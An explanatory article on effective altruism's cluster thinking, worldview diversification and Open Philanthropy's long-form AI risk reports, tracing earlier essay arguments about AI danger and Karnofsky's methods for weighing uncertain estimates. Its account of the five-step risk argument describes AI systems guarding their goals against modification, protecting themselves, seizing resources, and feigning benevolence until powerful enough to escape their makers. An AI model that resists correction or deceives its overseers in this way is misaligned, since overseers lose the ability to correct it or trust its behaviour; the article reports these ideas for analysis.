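# Cluster thinking, worldview diversification and the long-form AI risk report in effective altruism

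## Arguments about AI risk before the reports, and the terms needed

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as they can with their time and money. A dollar spent on malaria nets cannot also pay for pandemic preparedness, so members must compare problems that have little in common. Some of those comparisons depend on guesses about events that have never happened, such as the arrival of machines more capable than people.

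Between 2011 and 2021, the people who built Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, developed three ways of handling such guesses. Cluster thinking means deciding by weighing the conclusions of several models, while limiting how much any uncertain model can count. Worldview diversification means dividing resources among several plausible worldviews (sets of debatable moral and empirical assumptions, each favouring one kind of giving) instead of backing the single best guess. The long-form report is a document of tens to hundreds of pages that answers one question with explicit probabilities, stated confidence and outside review. The best-known reports are about AI, and they took up questions about its dangers that people had already argued over for decades, mostly in essays.

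### The argument in essay form

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, might have been the first to state the essentials. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He raised the danger in a proviso rather than as a warning, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

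By the 2000s, the proviso had become the main subject of discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote long essays on it, and Bostrom wrote papers on human extinction, the ethics of creating a superintelligence, and evolutionary pressure towards software minds that care only about reproducing. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) drew on all of these and gives most of the argument in a few pages. The argument has five steps.

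1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw no reason to treat the human brain as a ceiling, since humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest.

2. Such machines can improve themselves. Good's inference took one sentence: designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at all such activities can design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the mechanism for software. An AI that gets better at writing the internal functions of an AI can rewrite its own.

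3. Capability does not imply good goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction and put the danger down to indifference. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, and a machine programmed with the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Nor would more intelligence repair the goal. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, would refuse it, and the authors expected most goal-directed systems to guard their goals in the same way. They meant the example as a hope that good goals could last, but it works equally well for bad ones.

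4. Most goals reward gaining power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in a summary on his site Self-Aware Systems (2007), reasoned that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

5. So the default outcome is bad. People need scarce resources to live, and a superintelligent system could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some other purpose. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. Good behaviour in early tests would then prove little. Yudkowsky wrote on his own site that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the whole future of intelligence that originates on Earth.

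"Default" here means "unless somebody deliberately prevents it". Yudkowsky's remedy was Friendly AI, his term for a system with benevolent motives that stay stable while it rewrites itself. His argument therefore concluded with a research programme and an appeal for people to join it.

Early critics questioned how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that an AI might face diminishing returns once it had made the easiest improvements, but gave reasons to expect rapid improvement anyway, chiefly that there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the first capable program. The computer scientist Drew McDermott based an objection on a conjecture from complexity theory, the study of which problems computers can solve quickly. Muehlhauser (2012) answered that the argument requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms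 humans, not that it improve without limit. That answer is fair, but it leaves open how long the process takes, and if it is slow, people have time to notice and react.

The last step has a different weakness. It calls disaster the default outcome, which is a claim about likelihood, but the 2010 paper gives no probability. The paper often uses "may", "might" and "could": AIs *may* have other uses for resources, and a broad range of designs *could* cause extinction. If the steps about goals and power hold, they show only that a disaster is possible.

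### Dates, probabilities and adjustable assumptions

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their first paragraph that the institute "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". They were not highly confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades, but they could not rule it out. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, not a hardware problem that would yield to Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). This made a date especially hard to give, because forecasters can extend a hardware trend but have no similar trend for insight. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already extended the hardware trend to the computing power of the brain, and Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast would later do something similar.

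Good had been bolder, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of his quotations). At least one of the essayists therefore gave both a date and a rough probability. But the passage includes no derivation, so a reader cannot tell which assumption to correct now that the century has ended without such a machine.

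Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive also came from surveys, separately from the arguments about risk. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, lists a 2005 survey in which twenty-six technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for AI able to replicate the functions of a human brain. At a 2011 conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, participants gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the thirty-five-year gap doesn't show that opinion changed. Neither median came with reasons that a sceptic could examine.

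Missing probabilities matter more than they seem to, because small doubts multiply along a chain. Suppose a reader gives each of the five steps a 90% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. At 70% a step it has about 17%. Two readers could both call every step "likely" and still differ by a factor of more than three on the conclusion, and nothing in an essay would bring that disagreement to light. (Multiplying in this way has pitfalls of its own, which Yudkowsky later made into a criticism of the reports.)

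An essay is also awkward to revise in part. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length analysis of how to design a benevolent machine. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, so readers who had found some of the book persuasive could not tell which parts were wrong.

The Singularity Institute did make one serious attempt at a forecast whose assumptions users could adjust. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented a web application called The Uncertain Future and wrote that there had been "few to no" efforts to tackle the full forecasting problem. Its developers did most of the work in the summer of 2008, and the Singularity Institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. Users answered a series of questions, giving a range of uncertainty for each, and could borrow sample projections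 from experts in semiconductors, neuroscience and other fields. The program computed what those answers implied about when human-level AI would arrive. According to the tool's page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the aim was to replace the single specific story with a distribution over futures.

So the idea of an adjustable AI forecast did not begin with Open Philanthropy. *The Uncertain Future* did not last, however. It ran as a Java applet, and a commenter on its LessWrong page pointed out that by 2013 Java in the browser was effectively dead. Another commenter gave up after about the sixth question, when the program stopped showing what the numbers in the boxes meant. The questions also led only to a forecast date, so the steps of the argument about goals and power remained in prose.

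### GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Yudkowsky and colleagues ended their appeal by inviting cost-benefit analyses of ways to reduce AI risk. The people who eventually took up that kind of work came from charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find and recommend charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of any size. In 2011, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, until then a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, founded Good Ventures. They recall in *Our Story* that they intended to give away the vast majority of their wealth.

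GiveWell's method suited malaria nets, which researchers can test in trials, but it did not suit a couple with billions of dollars and no fixed cause. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (8 September 2011), Karnofsky launched a branch of GiveWell's research that would consider any opportunity in any sector. It started with about a quarter of the staff's research time and $1 million that donors had committed in advance, and Karnofsky promised to publish rankings of the opportunities it found. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (June 2012), he reported that the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" while keeping separate legal identities and control of their own money.

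The name changed three times after that. On 20 August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky's *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) explained that "Open" referred both to considering many causes and to publishing the reasoning. At that point the project was only a brand, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became a separate company on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that the two groups had different criteria and that the separation would protect GiveWell's reputation for uncontroversial work from the project's more debatable bets. The organisation dropped the word "Project" in late 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the change to around December. The main AI reports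 were published in 2020 and 2021, under the shorter name.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, and it wanted a name that other donors would not think was synonymous with Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives as another reason that the organisation's early openness, which included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, "didn't scale well" as it grew.

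A funder who is persuaded that AI might be dangerous still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, when to spend it, and what to stop funding to pay for it. Coefficient Giving calls the choice of causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and judges causes by their importance (how many individuals they affect, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and their tractability (how much further progress money can buy). Businesses can be roughly compared by profit, and unprofitable ones eventually run out of money. Philanthropy has no shared measure of success and no mechanism that moves money away from bad choices. The expected date of human-level AI also matters to a funder in a way it did not for Good. A funder who expects it in fifteen years should back people already trained in the field, whereas one who expects it in eighty can pay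 for graduate students and wait.

### The terms

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 100 lives. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so $100 is four orders of magnitude more than one cent.

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) works through a case that needs both terms. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that campaigns for corporate pledges spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's must conclude that the campaigns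 do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the person's year a hundred times more must still conclude that they do 100 times as much, and someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters must conclude that they do none.

An expected-value calculation reduces this spread to one figure. Karnofsky gave the example of a 10% chance that a chicken deserves 10% of the weight of a human. If the other 90% goes to the view that chickens count for nothing, the campaigns come out 100 times as good as the nets (0.1 × 0.1 × 10,000). By this calculation, a donor with these beliefs should give everything to the campaigns, despite thinking there is a 90% chance that chickens count for nothing. Karnofsky distrusted such results because most of the numbers behind them are "very poorly grounded and non-robust". By robustness he meant how likely a conclusion is to survive more information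 and better models.

To compare AI with nets or hens, a forecaster must first define the event being forecast. Open Philanthropy's staff chose transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that took over most scientific research and multiplied the pace of invention would probably qualify, but a program that only beats every human at chess does not. An earlier Open Philanthropy page on AI forecasting had used a milestone defined by ability rather than effects, "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

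A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI system in FLOP. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP every second performs nearly 10²⁰ in a day. Because training runs can differ by many orders of magnitude, forecasters usually work with the exponent, and an error of a factor of two hardly matters to them.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who states the yearly average every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts will not show which days are more likely to be rainy. A single forecast is also not enough to show good calibration. If someone gives transformative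 AI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, either outcome is consistent with that forecast, so the forecaster has to be judged on many other predictions whose outcomes are already known.

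## Cluster thinking, 2011–2014

Karnofsky published GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* on 18 August 2011, three weeks before he announced GiveWell Labs. He criticised donors who rely on explicit estimates, writing down a formula for the good that each dollar does, filling it with rough guesses and giving to whatever scores highest. He objected that these donors treat a guess the same as a well-tested figure, so long as the guess seems as likely to be too low as too high. He did not object to maximising expected value as a goal, though several readers thought he did.

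### The adjustment formula

One of his examples came from an argument about deworming. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more to effective charities, considered a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life. Crouch calculated that even if the charity wasted the other 26%, the cost would rise only to $4.60 ($3.40 divided by 0.74), still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for treating tuberculosis. He concluded that donors could recommend the charity without examining the rest of its work. His calculation allows for waste, but not for the chance that the $3.40 is itself badly wrong. GiveWell's staff later found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid, as they wrote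 in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

Karnofsky's simplest illustration was a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, and a rule used by BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, explains why. The site added ten imaginary reviews at its average rating of 3.66 to each beer's real reviews. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

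A charity estimate has no review count, so Karnofsky used the spread of its likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose that a donor's experience of how much good actions usually do (the prior) follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s². Someone then offers an estimate E, whose error follows a bell curve with variance e². Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Since the prior mean is 0, this comes to:

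adjusted value = E × s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 10 × 1/(1 + 1), which is 5. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 becomes 100 × 1/(1 + 10,000), or about 0.01, which is about 500 times smaller than the first result even though the original estimate was ten times larger.

Karnofsky offered this adjustment as an answer to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. A large enough number makes paying look like the better choice, however unlikely the threat is. People often respond by applying a heavy but fixed discount, such as assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, which a large enough claim can still outweigh. With Karnofsky's adjustment, a claim of X with an error of X is worth X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1.

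| Claimed value, with an error of the same size | After a flat 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, an estimate of 100 would become 50. It also depends on the prior being a bell curve. With s set to 1, the prior puts the chance that an action is truly worth 10 or more at about 1 in 10²³, so the donor has almost ruled out exceptional opportunities before looking at any evidence. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, made a related objection in the comments on the GiveWell post. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but denied that Pascal's Mugging called for this kind of curve, and noted that even health programmes depart from it, since some save as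 much money as they cost. Karnofsky replied that the curve was a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments did not need it. The answer to the mugger does need something like it, though, because if the prior assigns more probability to extreme values, the adjusted value need not fall as the claim grows.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He supposed that a charity in the top 5% saves a life for $100. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, but if they span one, the cost is about $260. Karnofsky wrote that he could not usefully state his own prior, and told Barry that the best use of the formula was to argue against formal calculation and in favour of rules of thumb.

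One of those rules, to put much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, contains most of what he later called cluster thinking. Under the formula, with s at 1, a single estimate of 10 with an error of 3 becomes 1. Nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 3, have a combined error of 1, so together they become 5. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treated the 2011 post as a proposed answer to the optimizer's curse, which is that anyone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Karnofsky had not mentioned the problem by name.

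Amodei thought that explicit calculation was often the wrong tool. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, a theoretically valid but hopelessly impractical method. He also doubted that he would ever face a meaningful choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that fights poverty. The existential risks he took seriously in 2011 were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

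### The Singularity Institute, 2012

The Singularity Institute's argument involved stakes almost as large as the mugger's. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and on 11 May 2012 Karnofsky posted his answer, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and gave three objections to its argument.

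He doubted that "Friendly" AI would be safe even if the institute managed to build it. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that the machine's goals were good, he thought the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

His second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked as a tool, that very capable AI probably would too, and that tools were much safer. His prediction about AI has held up poorly, since developers now routinely run language models as agents, and later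 critics have said that the line between tools and agents is hard to draw.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on more separate assumptions than its supporters noticed. Less general AI programs might change the world so much before a superintelligence arrived that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, had suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

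Karnofsky gave no derivation for either 90% figure, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for his doubts about Friendly AI. His critique therefore has the same weakness as the essays he criticised, although readers can see how strongly he held each view.

He then judged the organisation by outward evidence. It lacked impressive endorsements, had done little to test its claim to unusual insight into rationality, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. These facts bear on whether a donation would help, though not on whether AI is dangerous. Some supporters answered that even a tiny chance of success would justify the money. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, referred to his earlier posts, and added that the institute's own leaders also rejected the argument.

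Karnofsky had already written on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

### The 2014 post

By 2014 Karnofsky had found that some readers thought his formula was flawed and that many had not engaged with it because it was so abstract. That June he explained his reasoning again, mostly in prose, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*.

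In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever follows from combining the guesses in a single model. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, each with its own model, and compares only the conclusions, giving less weight to those from more uncertain perspectives. Both methods can use expected-value calculations and draw on the same facts.

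Karnofsky's example was a choice between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then corrects for doubts. In the example, this means halving Charity A's estimate to allow for optimistic evidence and halving it again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter. Charity B's estimate takes successive cuts of 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. Charity B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times Charity A's, which can easily happen if the estimate counts everyone who might one day live in space.

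A cluster thinker gives Charity B only a little credit for its high estimate. They choose Charity A because its estimate is good and unlikely to be far wrong, its organisation is stronger, experts support it, and it has a better record.

Three ideas produce the difference. Robustness is how well a conclusion would survive better models, and it is separate from precision. A person can assign a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a charity failing for some unforeseen reason, but only the coin estimate is robust. Sandboxing means limiting how much a conclusion with low robustness can count, no matter what the conclusion is. Karnofsky gave such an argument no more weight if it put the promise of animal welfare at 100,000 times that of global poverty than if it put it at 10 times. Regression to normality means requiring more robustness for stranger conclusions, and a cluster thinker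 can do this by treating "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives.

Karnofsky did not claim that these ideas were original. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had distinguished foxes, forecasters who draw on many ideas, from hedgehogs, who rely on one. Muehlhauser had written about combining several models and then adjusting the result. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, had compared relying on many weak arguments with relying on one relatively strong one, and Nick Beckstead, another former employee, had proposed treating common sense as a prior.

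### Testing the arguments for it

Karnofsky's first argument was that one bad step can ruin a chain of reasoning. His example was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten propositions that together supported signing up, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 2.8%. If the correct probability for one step is instead 0.001%, the result falls to about 4 in 10 million.

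Multiplying the probabilities in a chain is legitimate when each one assumes that the earlier steps went well. *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, a LessWrong post with its own chain, follows this rule. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* then collected other people's answers to a similar list of questions, where each answer is the chance that something goes wrong given that everything before it has gone right. If two questions cover nearly the same failure, the second probability is close to zero, so the chain does not count that failure twice.

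However, Karnofsky's example is less damaging to sequence thinking than it looks. Someone who thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.00001 should use the average, about 0.35, which only halves the final answer, to 1.4%. Even a 10% chance of such an error at each of the ten steps leaves a final probability of about 1%. The answer falls to near 4 in 10 million only if someone is almost sure that a particular step fails, and then the error is easy to correct. Karnofsky added that overlooked conditions usually make a plan less likely to work. That is true of extra requirements, but a chain can also leave out other routes to the same result, and adding those raises the probability.

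Karnofsky answered this kind of repair in another argument. He said that a drunk person who has concluded that jumping from a height is an excellent idea should not try to estimate how far the alcohol has distorted the calculation, because the same drunken mind would make the estimate. A firm limit on strange conclusions works better. Sober people also overrate their own reasoning, so the argument applies to them too, though less strongly the better their judgement is. This seems to be the strongest part of his case, because it explains why he wanted a limit on weight and not just a larger discount.

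He also cited successful forecasters, who usually combine several models and distrust any that gives very different results from the others. In a forecasting system, he wrote, a component that differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰ would probably contain a coding error. The comparison only partly fits, because an election forecast is a percentage and no correctly coded component can give a figure 10¹⁰ times as large as a sensible one, whereas causes may differ in value by large factors. Forecasters can also check their methods against results, which a funder of work on the distant future cannot. In the comments on the GiveWell post, Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, offered a different explanation for extreme gaps between causes. He thought they often arose because people counted the largest possible gains for only one of the causes, for example by including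 future generations on one side only. If he was right, a model that treated causes consistently would remove much of the problem without sandboxing.

Karnofsky's remaining arguments concerned habits more than accuracy. He argued that fanatics have often justified terrible acts with a single overriding goal, and that limiting how much speculative benefits can count makes such reasoning harder. He expected most of a donation's effects to be ones nobody had listed, and thought ordinary morality and expert opinion were often a better guide to those effects than a model. He also believed that people with one dominant estimate tend to act on it too soon, when they could still be learning.

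### What each method is for

Karnofsky wrote in the GiveWell post that the world needed more sequence thinking, even more than it needed cluster thinking. An explicit chain of reasoning lets critics challenge specific steps, and it can lead to conclusions that conventional wisdom would have blocked. He therefore recommended sequence thinking for discussion and discovery, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options. He thought GiveWell's estimates of the cost per life saved had probably been more useful for exposing disagreements and raising new questions than for ranking charities.

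This division also let him support ideas he expected to turn out partly wrong. He had started GiveWell in that spirit, believing that its founders had noticed something important but did not yet know exactly what. A large funder could support several causes at once even if their assumptions contradicted each other, an idea he later developed into worldview diversification.

### Objections and replies

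Since a cluster thinker's weights are hard to write down, other people cannot easily check them. Helen Toner, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, said that someone who answers each refuted argument with another may be rationalising. Karnofsky agreed that cluster thinking and rationalising were hard to tell apart and said that he often mistook each for the other. Beckstead worried that he might rationalise in this way himself, since a person with ten reasons can lose one and feel no need to re-examine the other nine. Karnofsky replied that sequence thinkers can rationalise too, because they have to guess so many of their numbers, but conceded that their openness gives critics a better chance of catching them.

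Robert Wiblin, later the host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argued that sandboxing makes people ignore discoveries. He imagined a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system and prefers another charity to one that promotes space colonisation. When astronomers find 10²² stars, the donor's choice stays the same because the space charity already had the maximum score for importance. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking would fail less often than sequence thinking, but in the cases that mattered most. Karnofsky answered that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational, and he denied that his method sacrificed expected value for a better typical result.

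His own history partly supports Wiblin. In the same GiveWell post, he listed ideas that he first resisted as naive chains of logic but later considered extremely important, including the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries and the views of people focused on the long-term future about the worst global catastrophic risks. He changed his mind when he learned how much work lay behind these arguments. So a cluster thinker can accept a strange truth, but only after someone has investigated it thoroughly, which may delay a funder by years.

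Beckstead raised a different problem. He thought that one very uncertain but very important perspective should be able to outweigh several more certain ones, which might not happen if perspectives were weighed by certainty alone. If someone can imagine a way an action would cause a nuclear meltdown, that possibility should be able to stop the action, outweighing more certain considerations about rudeness or company policy. Karnofsky clarified that robustness limits how much weight an argument can get, and that importance still counts within that limit. He gave no rule for setting the limit.

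A further objection is that a good single model can include outside views such as expert opinion and track records, as the sequence thinker in Karnofsky's own example did. Beckstead suggested giving each model a probability and averaging their estimates. In one of his examples, one model values a bet at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. Karnofsky's formula for combining models gives about 1,089, while an average with equal probabilities gives 5,500. Beckstead found the lower figure implausible because the second model assigns almost no probability to values that low. Karnofsky defended it because the first model assigns even less probability to values far above 1,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, thought that when two models with such low uncertainty disagree so sharply, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the right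 response is to find out which.

Averaging removes the sandbox, which limits how much any one model can influence a decision. A model with an estimate of 10¹² adds 10¹⁰ to the average even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the technical supplement to the 2014 post, Karnofsky rejected adjusting a probability for uncertainty and then using it like any other, because a person should hesitate more when the reasoning behind a probability is shakier. Someone who wants to use a single model therefore has to add and defend an assumption that limits the effect of extreme claims, as the narrow prior did in 2011.

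In 2025 an attendee of EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, wrote that other attendees kept dismissing a policy or technical success as worthless unless a second, harder success followed. The writer thought the easier success might still matter a great deal if the harder one never came, and described the disagreement as one between cluster and sequence thinking. A critic replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model, and that Karnofsky had been contrasting the use of one model with the use of several. The writer's side agreed that a sequence thinker could do this, but maintained that sequence thinkers tend to include too few causal links in their models and so mistake helpful steps for necessary ones. The critic suspected that this claim rested on impressions. The critic was right about the definitions, because Karnofsky's distinction concerns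 how people combine models, good or bad, and a person who forgets a causal link has a poor model. Finding out whether people who rely on one model forget more links would require checking their track records.

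## Worldview diversification, 2015 onwards

Cluster thinking has no rule for dividing a budget. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had a large budget and was choosing causes and hiring people to lead work on them. In *Worldview Diversification*, published on 13 December 2016, Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy would put significant resources behind every worldview its staff found highly plausible.

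A worldview in his sense combines moral and empirical assumptions with views about how to handle uncertainty. Two donors might agree that future generations matter enormously and still fund different things, because one thinks nobody can predict what a grant will do in 200 years.

### Reasons to split the money

Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should not diversify for the reason investors do, which is fear of losing everything. A foundation that achieves nothing suffers no penalty comparable to bankruptcy, so in his view it should accept a high risk of failure for a chance of doing a great deal of good.

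Some people still defend diversification on grounds of risk. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, an EA Forum post, considers the case where returns never diminish. A donor who maximises expected value then gives everything to the cause with the best average estimate, however uncertain, while a donor who minimises the worst possible loss splits the money. A commenter questioned whether such caution belongs in ethics. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping both of two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. Both people prefer the gamble, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%, but a sufficiently risk-averse donor refuses it. The example supports Karnofsky's decision to argue for diversification on other grounds.

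Karnofsky began from deep uncertainty, arguing that any of several worldviews might prove to be the best guide if the staff reasoned better about what they already knew. Some people would back the far future even if the arguments for it had a 99% chance of being wrong, because the payoff is so large if they are right. Karnofsky had a different kind of doubt, which he could not model formally and compared to cluster thinking. All things considered, he put the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark of expected value". That is a strong assumption, since his own figures for hens and malaria nets could differ by a factor of 10,000.

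Karnofsky's argument also relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. If there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others, giving one share of money to each produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, whereas giving all ten shares to the best one produces 5 × 2 = 10. The case for spreading the money is stronger if the estimates are wrong. If one worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which, spreading the money yields at least 1,008 units, while giving it all to the one that looks best yields 208 on average. Karnofsky added that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and that some causes, such as cash transfers to poor people, can absorb far more money before returns fall.

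He also imagined people with irreconcilable values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will fund the others' causes too. By his estimate of returns, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money would still achieve half as much by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to share the winnings. Unlike the friends' promise, however, this agreement was never actually made, so the argument will persuade only people who think that an agreement they would have made can bind them.

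The remaining reasons are practical. Building a team takes years, so a funder with staff in several causes can expand quickly if its views change, which Karnofsky called option value. Such a funder can also advise donors with different values, and a funder with ten long shots learns more from its results than one with a single long shot. These benefits justify keeping a team in each cause, but they do not determine how much money each cause should get. Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

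### The decision on AI

Worldview diversification explained how a funder could make AI a major priority without giving up everything else. It did not produce Open Philanthropy's decision to do so, which came seven months earlier.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. Under his more detailed definition, AI would probably count as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. It would also count if it could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly human cost, or if AI weapons or surveillance themselves drove such a transition.

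The most useful survey of researchers he could find gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but he suspected that most people had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers who were his friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He wrote that the figure rested on too many undocumented conversations for him to make a convincing case in one post. Readers could see his probability and how confident he was in it, but could not check most of the reasoning.

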